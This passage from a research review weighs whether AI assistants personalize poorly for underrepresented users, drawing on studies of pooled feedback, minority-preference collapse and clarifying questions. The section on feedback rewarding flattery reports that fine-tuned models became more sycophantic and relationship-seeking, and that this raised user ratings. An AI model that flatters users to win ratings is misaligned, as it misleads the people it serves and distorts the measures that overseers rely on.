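By the same measure, *GRAVITY* did well in all four countries. Its advantage over existing methods exceeded 10% in Japan, while in Brazil the method that invented preferences from demographics alone did about 3% better. A larger benefit in Japan would count against the hypothesis that personalization works worse outside the West. But GPT-4o simulated the Japanese readers, and simulated users are least reliable for the groups a model knows least about.

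Dey and colleagues also asked 120 people, 30 from each country, to rank three descriptions of each of ten books. Participants preferred the *GRAVITY* description to the original 86.7% of the time. They ranked it first 61.3% of the time, compared with 30.9% for a method that personalizes through prompts alone. These figures combine all four countries. None of the descriptions was a generic rewrite, so some of the preference may be for livelier writing.

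The 400 reviewers had each rated at least 50 books, so they had revealed far more about themselves than most people do. A user who has never posted a review would have to supply that information in some other way. Training a smaller model on preferences invented by GPT-4o can teach it to use a profile, but can't supply information that GPT-4o lacked about a group. If GPT-4o is wrong about what Ethiopian readers value, the smaller model will learn the same mistake.

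### Four models, compared blind

*PRISM-X*, by Kirk and colleagues, is the most direct test of whether learning from real people's feedback improves personalization. In 2023, a group of 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers from 21 language models. About two years later, 530 of them, born in 52 countries, returned and talked to four models without knowing which was which.

The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B. The prompted model was Llama with either 8 or 70 billion parameters, and it received the participant's demographics, either alone or with a summary of their preferences. Kirk and colleagues made the other two models by fine-tuning the 8B model on the 2023 ratings.

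The pooled model was trained as if all the ratings came from one person. The personalized model also learned an embedding for each user. It trained on every comparison twice, once with the user's own embedding and once with a generic one.

Each participant talked to all four models about a subject of their choice, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. The table shows which model's first answer they liked best and how they rated whole conversations on a scale from 0 to 100:

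| Model | Chosen after one answer (%) | Rating compared with generic |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 17.7 | −3.6 |
| Generic | 22.0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5 | +4.3 |
| Fine-tuned with user embeddings | 31.8 | +5.8 |

Individual adaptation added only about 1.5 points to the gain from pooled ratings. The difference was statistically significant in the ratings but not in the final rankings. Compared with the generic model, participants said they would pay $0.43 more per week for the personalized model and $0.33 more for the pooled model.

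Kirk and colleagues suggest that most people may want similar things. They also raise the possibility that participants asked about the same subjects as in 2023, so the pooled model had already learned which answers suited people who ask such questions. The amount of data may also have mattered, because the original participants averaged only about 46 ratings each.

Answer length explains some of the differences. The fine-tuned models' first answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would choose an answer by about 1.6. Adjusting for length reduced the personalized model's advantage over the generic one from 5.8 points to 3.3 and the pooled model's from 4.3 to 2.5, leaving the personalized model 0.7 points ahead of the pooled one. The prompted model's deficit shrank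 from 3.6 points to 2.0.

The poor result for prompting may not apply to today's commercial assistants. Kirk and colleagues used fairly small open models and didn't optimize the prompts. They expect prompting to work better with the strongest models.

### Were the participants underrepresented?

The sample was less diverse than its 52 countries suggest. About 62% of participants were born in the United States, the United Kingdom or elsewhere in Europe. Only 14 were born in Asia, and 47 of the 49 born in Africa came from South Africa. About 60% were native English speakers, and only one person described their English as basic.

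The main analyses in *PRISM-X* compare results by conversation topic, not by region or ethnic group. A regional comparison would also be imprecise. The personalized model's 5.8-point advantage has a margin of error of about 1.3 points for the whole sample, but by a rough calculation, the margin would be about 4 points for participants born in Africa and 8 for those born in Asia. The study therefore shows that feedback helps on average, but it can't show whether it helps underrepresented users less.

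It also can't show that the raters' diversity improved the pooled model. To test that, the researchers would have needed to train another model on the same number of ratings from a narrower group, such as Americans with degrees.

### Feedback also rewards flattery

Fine-tuning made the models more sycophantic, or more likely to flatter users and agree with them. GPT-5.4 rated the conversations on several traits from 1 to 10. The fine-tuned models scored 0.50 points higher than the other two models on sycophancy and 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking, which includes acting like a friend and claiming shared experiences. They also scored 0.46 higher on specificity, which measures how concrete and tailored an answer is.

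Participants gave higher ratings for all three traits. Among conversations of equal length, ratings were 4.9 points higher for each extra point of specificity and 2.3 points higher for each extra point of sycophancy. Sycophancy also tended to escalate. When a user became more agreeable, the model's next reply tended to be more sycophantic, and vice versa.

Flattery can make ratings a less reliable measure of the gap between groups. If a model learned to flatter Ethiopian users more than American ones, the gap in ratings might close even though the advice or meal plans it gave Ethiopians were no better.

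### What happens to minority preferences?

Training on pooled feedback can make a model better for most people but worse for someone who disagrees with them. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods, most of which train a reward model to predict which of two answers a user will prefer. The comparison tests how well a system learns a user's preferences, but not how well it writes answers to suit them.

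One dataset has eight simulated users, each based on a different existing reward model. The eighth user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. A system that learned the majority's preferences perfectly would be wrong about this user about two thirds of the time, but could still have a good average score. If it was right 90% of the time for the other seven users, its average across all eight would be 83%.

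As expected, a reward model trained on everyone's choices failed for the eighth user, while one trained only on that user's choices succeeded. A shared model with a learned representation of each user, the approach used in *PRISM-X*, had the best average accuracy. It was up to 6% more accurate than separate models because it could learn from similar users. But it only partly captured the eighth user's preferences, much as recommender systems perform poorly on niche tastes.

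The benefit of personalization depended on how much users disagreed. In one dataset, five real people chose between summaries of Reddit posts. Each agreed with the majority 81% to 87% of the time, and nearly all the personalization methods performed about equally well. On data with deliberately opposed preferences, the methods' performance differed by up to 36%. The small benefit of user embeddings in *PRISM-X* may therefore be partly because its participants often agreed, and it doesn't imply that someone with rare preferences would benefit as little.

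When Dong and colleagues fine-tuned an existing reward model for single users, its scores on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20%. The losses were substantial with the two synthetic datasets and negligible with the Reddit summaries.

### Starting with 30 comparisons

A new user can't supply thousands of ratings, so Dong and colleagues tested how well several methods adapted to new simulated users after 30, 100 or 300 comparisons. One method found the existing user with the most similar preferences and applied that user's reward model. It did only slightly better than the pooled model, which suggests that assistants may gain little by assigning new users to a group of similar people.

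A method called Group Preference Optimization (GPO) did much better. It trains on many users to learn how to infer a person's preferences from a few examples. With 30 to 300 comparisons, it came close to the accuracy of a reward model trained on all of a user's data.

This result suggests that a system can learn about an individual quickly, which is promising for underrepresented users. But GPO failed to learn individual preferences in the dataset where users disagreed most, and adding data there didn't help. The simulated users also never contradicted themselves, so a real person would probably have to make more than 30 comparisons, and even 30 is a lot to ask of someone who wants a meal plan.

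### Drifting toward the popular choice

Stating a preference doesn't guarantee that a fine-tuned model will follow it. *PrefMoE* (Lyu, Zhang and van de Weijer, 2026) describes a failure called group preference collapse in personalized models that answer questions about images. A model trained on many users drifts toward the most popular choice. If most users prefer yoga, for example, it may suggest yoga to someone who prefers another activity. The collapse occurred even in fine-tuned models with the user's preferences listed in the prompt.

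Lyu and colleagues count an answer as a collapse only if it is unacceptable to the user and closer to a more popular preference. They propose two causes. Common preferences may outweigh rare ones during training, and the model may fail to identify the preference relevant to the question when it answers.

One system represents each user's preferences as a shared average plus an individual offset, and its training gives more weight to rare preferences. It also creates artificial users by recombining the preferences of real ones, so that the model trains on more varied combinations. For each question, another component selects the user's relevant preferences.

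The test of the new system used data covering 50 human users. With the model LLaVA-1.5-7B and no earlier conversation, accuracy on questions about preferences was 44.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 67.3% with the new system. The rate of collapse toward popular choices fell from 34.3% to 12.3%. If accuracy and collapse are both shares of all answers, other errors fell only from about 21.6% to 20.4%, and nearly all the improvement would have come from preventing collapse.

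The study is evidence that training can protect rare preferences, but "rare" here means uncommon among the users in the dataset. A preference could be rare among 50 people and still appear in millions of web pages. The study therefore shows how fine-tuning can disadvantage minorities, but not whether a lack of pretraining data also does. It also used LLaVA-1.5, which is an old model.

### Do some groups gain less?

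*P-GenRM*, another system that predicts individual users' preferences, provides some evidence against a gap. Its accuracy was 65.3% when every sample counted equally and 65.2% when every group of users counted equally. If it had been much less accurate for groups with few samples, the second figure would have been clearly lower.

Poor results for one small group could still cancel out good results for another. These figures also measure final accuracy, not how much accuracy improved. A group with few samples in the test could have plenty of text in the pretraining data.

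By contrast, *Whose Values?*, a study of value judgements, found larger gains for some groups than for others. Unequal gains fit the hypothesis better, but they support it only if the groups that gained less are also underrepresented in the pretraining data.

### What kinds of feedback do people accept?

Feedback can help only people who are willing to give it. At the end of *PRISM-X*, participants rated six sources of information for personalization on usefulness, comfort and whether they would keep control. These are the approximate averages, from 0 to 100:

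| What the model would learn from | Acceptability |
|---|---|
| Instructions the user wrote | 76 |
| The user's ratings of answers | 73 |
| Full chat history | 64 |
| Demographics | 61 |
| Psychological characteristics | 50 |
| Facial expressions or eye movements | 36 |

Participants preferred methods where they deliberately told the model something. Chat history scored much closer to written instructions on usefulness than on comfort or control. These opinions come from the same mostly Western sample, and people elsewhere may feel differently.

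Written instructions also seem to last. About 22 months after participants wrote down how an AI model should behave, they reread what they had written, and 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences.

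## Does asking people work better than guessing about them?

In most tests that compare the two, asking users what they want works better than guessing, though often only slightly. People also tend to prefer being asked, as participants in *PRISM-X* did. But an assistant uses its prior assumptions about users to choose questions and interpret answers, so asking may work least well for the people it guesses worst about.

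### How an assistant decides whether to ask

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, describe a system that decides in four steps:

1. A language model lists several things the user might want and gives each a weight.
2. It drafts questions and simulates the answers, to estimate how much each question would improve the final response.
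3. If the best question would improve the response by more than it costs the user to answer, the system asks it and adjusts the weights to fit the reply.
4. Otherwise, it stops and responds.

Suppose the woman in Gondar asks for a week of fasting meals. The assistant assigns a 70% probability to a diet with set eating hours, 20% to a Ramadan fast and 10% to an Orthodox fast. If a plan is useful only when it fits her kind of fast, the best guess has a 70% chance of success by the assistant's estimates.

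The assistant could first ask whether she eats eggs and dairy while fasting. Suppose it expects 95% of people on an Orthodox fast to say no, but only 5% of the others. A "no" would raise the probability of an Orthodox fast from 10% to 68%, and the assistant would change the plan. Averaged over both possible answers, its chance of success would rise by six percentage points, to 76%. The question is worth asking if that gain matters more to her than the effort of answering.

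Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their system on cooking tasks for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% of new users' preferences when its prompt included other users' preferences as examples, compared with about 50% for an assistant that always asked and 44% for one fine-tuned to ask questions. Their system also asked about a fifth as many questions as the fine-tuned one.

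### Five minutes of questions

Much of this research builds on generative active task elicitation (GATE), which Li, Tamkin and colleagues introduced in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023). GPT-4 questioned people for five minutes and then predicted their answers to new questions. The study covered three subjects: which online articles a person would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept.

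GPT-4 asked some participants yes-or-no questions, asked others open questions, and made up examples for others to judge. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences. When the topic was articles, two further groups labelled existing examples. The study had 388 participants, with 20 to 30 for each combination of method and topic. Li and colleagues measured how much probability GPT-4 assigned to each person's real answers, and how quickly that probability rose during the five minutes.

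Asking questions improved GPT-4's predictions on all three subjects compared with having no information about the person, although for email addresses only the made-up examples gave a statistically significant improvement. Questions also worked better than the written paragraph in most comparisons. Yes-or-no questions worked better than the paragraph on every subject, but the study was too small to confirm this for the loaf of bread.

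Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph. Their paragraphs didn't always match their later choices. One person wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

Li and colleagues suggest that GATE could help people with rare preferences, but they didn't compare unusual participants with typical ones.

### Using other people's answers

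GATE relies on GPT-4 to infer what one answer implies about a person's other preferences. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, instead learn this from other users. Their system, CAPE, personalizes explanations by criteria such as humour, technical detail and the use of examples. They trained it on the complete preference profiles of 50 simulated users per problem.

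For each criterion, CAPE predicts what a new user wants from the answers so far. With the letters simplified, the formulas are:

prediction = m · z

variance = zᵀSz + s²

Here z records which other criteria the user has answered questions about, and the answers. The weights m describe how preferences were correlated among earlier users. S measures the uncertainty in those weights, and s² is the variation the weights don't account for. If people who want worked examples usually also want more detail, a request for examples raises the user's predicted preference for detail.

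One way to choose the next question is to calculate how much each would reduce uncertainty about everything else:

gain from asking about c = sum over other criteria of (variance now − expected variance after the answer)

CAPE asks the question with the largest gain, updates z with the answer, and repeats. A simpler rule, which worked slightly better on some subjects, is to ask about whatever CAPE predicts with the least certainty. After five questions, CAPE predicts the full profile, and GPT-4.1 writes an explanation to fit that profile.

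The table compares the results on a scale where 0 is a generic explanation and 100 is one written with the user's true profile:

| Method | Medicine | Maths | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to ask questions | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 |
| The same model, trained by reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| No questions, average user's preferences | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
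| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

CAPE also needed fewer questions than the model trained by reinforcement learning, which took 2.5 times as many to match CAPE in maths and seven times as many in medicine. In the other two subjects, that model did worse after 15 questions than CAPE did after one.

But asking CAPE's five questions scored only 4 to 6 points higher than using the average user's preferences and asking nothing. Most of its success came from information about the population. When Bose and colleagues removed the correlations between preferences, scores stayed close to the population average no matter how many questions the system asked. By contrast, choosing questions at random lowered the score by only about 0.01 on a five-point scale.

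The choice of question can matter more in other settings. *EgoVeil* (2026), a study of what people consider private in first-person video, compared two ways of choosing which decisions to ask them about. Asking selectively led to better later predictions from the same number of answers.

### Would CAPE mislead an assistant about an unusual user?

CAPE considers 15 criteria for each problem but asks about only five, so it has to infer the other ten from earlier users. It would probably guess wrong about someone whose preferences combine in an unusual way. In one example, a user rejects a conversational tone, and CAPE correctly infers that he may like formal definitions and asks about them next. Another user might dislike both. She could correct CAPE if it asked, but if it had run out of questions, she would get formal definitions.

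The variance formula does little to protect her, because it has no term for how badly CAPE predicted her earlier answers. Even if CAPE predicted all of a user's earlier answers wrong, those errors alone would not increase its estimated uncertainty about the rest.

Bose and colleagues didn't report results separately for unusual users. They removed the most common criteria to make the test harder, but they also removed any that fewer than three users cared about, which excluded the rarest preferences. They warn that the learned correlations could reproduce social biases.

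CAPE could learn how preferences correlate in Gondar if developers collected complete profiles from people there. Without them, it would start from the average of people elsewhere and interpret a Gondar user's answers as if she were one of those people.

### When questions make answers worse

*PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 21 models could improve their explanations by asking simulated users up to five questions. The models explained answers to problems from ten existing tests, and each user had hidden preferences about the explanation. A score of 100 means asking worked as well as having the user's full profile, and a negative score means the explanation suited the user worse than a generic one.

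Asking led to a negative score in 61 of the 210 combinations of model and test, or 29%. The table shows five of the tests, with averages calculated from the published scores:

| Test | Models with a negative score (of 21) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| LogiQA (logic) | 11 | 0.2 |
| MATH (maths) | 10 | 1.9 |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 6 | 6.3 |
| SocialIQA (social reasoning) | 4 | 10.1 |
| AIME (competition maths) | 5 | 11.9 |

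In competition maths, asking users about their preferences usually made explanations suit them better, but accuracy fell by 12.1%. On the common-sense test, accuracy rose by 5.4%. Across all ten tests, the models answered 65.2% of problems correctly without personalization, 61.8% when given the user's profile, and 60.1% when they had to ask questions. Most of the loss therefore came from trying to satisfy users' preferences rather than from asking about them.

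The models asked only about 1.5 questions on average, and explanations tended to suit users better when models asked more. But asking too little can't be the whole problem, because when the researchers set the number of questions, asking more made explanations suit users less well in maths and science, though it helped in social reasoning.

These results may not apply to a meal plan. The preferences in *PrefDisco* affected only how to explain a solution, but the right menu for someone who is fasting depends on her answers.

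### How asking can inherit the prior

An assistant that chooses questions by how much it expects to learn can underestimate what it doesn't know. For a yes-or-no preference to which it gives probability p, the expected information from asking, in bits, is:

information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If the assistant is 90% sure that a user wants eggs in her meal plan, it expects to gain 0.47 bits of information by asking. But if people in her group are actually split evenly, the answer provides 1 bit on average, more than twice as much. (GATE's participants were between the two, averaging 0.77 bits per test question.) If the assistant is only 60% sure whether she likes spicy food, it expects 0.97 bits from that question, so it asks about spice first and may never ask about eggs.

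Judging questions by their practical benefit doesn't solve the problem. The assistant estimates a 10% chance that its guess about eggs will be wrong, when the real chance is 50%. It will therefore skip the question whenever asking is more than 10% as bad as making a mistake, although asking would be worthwhile up to 50%.

An assistant that estimated its uncertainty correctly would ask most often when it knew least, so the harm again comes from an overconfident prior. In the fasting example, suppose the assistant had put the chance of the Orthodox fast at 1% instead of 10%, and the chance of the diet at 79%. If the person said no to eggs and dairy, the chance of the fast would rise only to 16%, and the diet would remain the best guess. Since neither answer would change the plan, the assistant would assign no value to asking.

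The prior also affects which possibilities the assistant considers. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' system, a language model lists what the user might want. If it lists only kinds of diet, the assistant will probably ask about eating hours and target weight. The model can revise the list after each reply, so an open question such as "What are the rules of your fast?" would give the user a better chance to correct it.

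Early questions can also narrow a conversation too soon. In one example from *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025), a simulated user wants restaurants in Mumbai and avoids spicy food. GPT-4o-mini asked about dietary restrictions in its third question. Qwen2.5-7B first asked about regions of India, dishes from Maharashtra and festivals, and didn't ask about dietary restrictions until its fifth question.

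### Do people know what they want?

People's stated priorities don't always match what they reward. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed the 2023 ratings that *PRISM-X* built on. Before rating any responses, 1,396 people had said how important seven qualities were to them, including factuality and creativity. The researchers represented each quality with a measurable feature of the text, such as the density of numbers and names for factuality. On average, people who gave a quality higher priority didn't clearly reward its feature more in their ratings.

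Of the features measured, length had the strongest association with ratings, but the survey hadn't asked about it. People's written comments were informative, though, since those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. Stated priorities were somewhat informative too, because people who said they cared about a quality gave higher ratings to models that others considered strong on it.

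This suggests asking people about concrete things, such as response length, instead of abstract values. But comments from a person's other conversations improved predictions of which response they would prefer by only 0.13 percentage points, from a baseline of 65.8%, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of what everyone likes. A rule against eggs and dairy may help much more than a comment about length, because a meal that breaks the rule is unusable.

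A second objection is that people may not have settled preferences to report. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they might buy, such as price, neckline and material. Participants could answer directly or first request examples or an explanation. Every participant needed help with at least one feature. They could state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after getting an explanation.

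Assistants can help people form preferences, but the five models that Saracay and colleagues tested did this poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right product 94.3% of the time when it had the user's full preferences. When simulated users had to work out what they wanted over five rounds of conversation, they chose the right product only 27.6% of the time. All five models asked questions and showed examples, but none explained technical features without being asked.

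The woman in Gondar already knows the rules of her fast, so an assistant should be able to learn them by asking her directly. She may need examples to decide what she feels like eating, and an assistant that knows few Ethiopian dishes would offer poor ones.

### What does answering cost?

Answering questions takes time, but answering five is much easier than making the 30 comparisons that the best method in Dong and colleagues' study needed.

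Language is a harder problem. If the assistant's Amharic is clumsy, a user may misunderstand the question, and the assistant may misread her reply. If they use English instead, she might have to work harder to explain herself. Yes-or-no questions would reduce both difficulties, but they let her correct only the assumptions the assistant asks about. GATE recruited English speakers, so its results can't show how well questioning works in a low-resource language.

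### Could asking close the gap?

*When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how asking can help people with unusual preferences. In the model, each user belongs to one of two types with opposite tastes but differs from that type on some features. The assistant gains a point for each feature it gets right and loses a point for each question it asks.

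Suppose a meal plan has ten features, 80% of users belong to the majority type, and people differ from their type on each feature 10% of the time. The expected scores are:

| | Majority user | Minority user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 9.00 | 1.00 | 7.40 |
| One question | 7.38 | 7.38 | 7.38 |
| One question, but the assistant thinks the minority is 5% of users | 8.10 | 0.90 | 6.66 |

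Asking one question closes the gap entirely and lowers the average only slightly, from 7.40 to 7.38. An assistant designed only to maximize the average would therefore ask nothing. Park and colleagues point out that the right number of questions depends on how much weight the designer gives to equality.

Their model assumes that the assistant knows how common each type of user is. The last row shows the result without that assumption. A typical minority user's answer then raises the probability that she belongs to the minority to only 32%, so the assistant still guesses that she has majority tastes, and answering the question hasn't helped her. An assistant is most likely to make this mistake about people who rarely appear in its training data.

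Asking people is a plausible remedy for poor personalization, and underrepresented users may need it most. However, a limited search found no trial that compared asking with guessing separately for these users.
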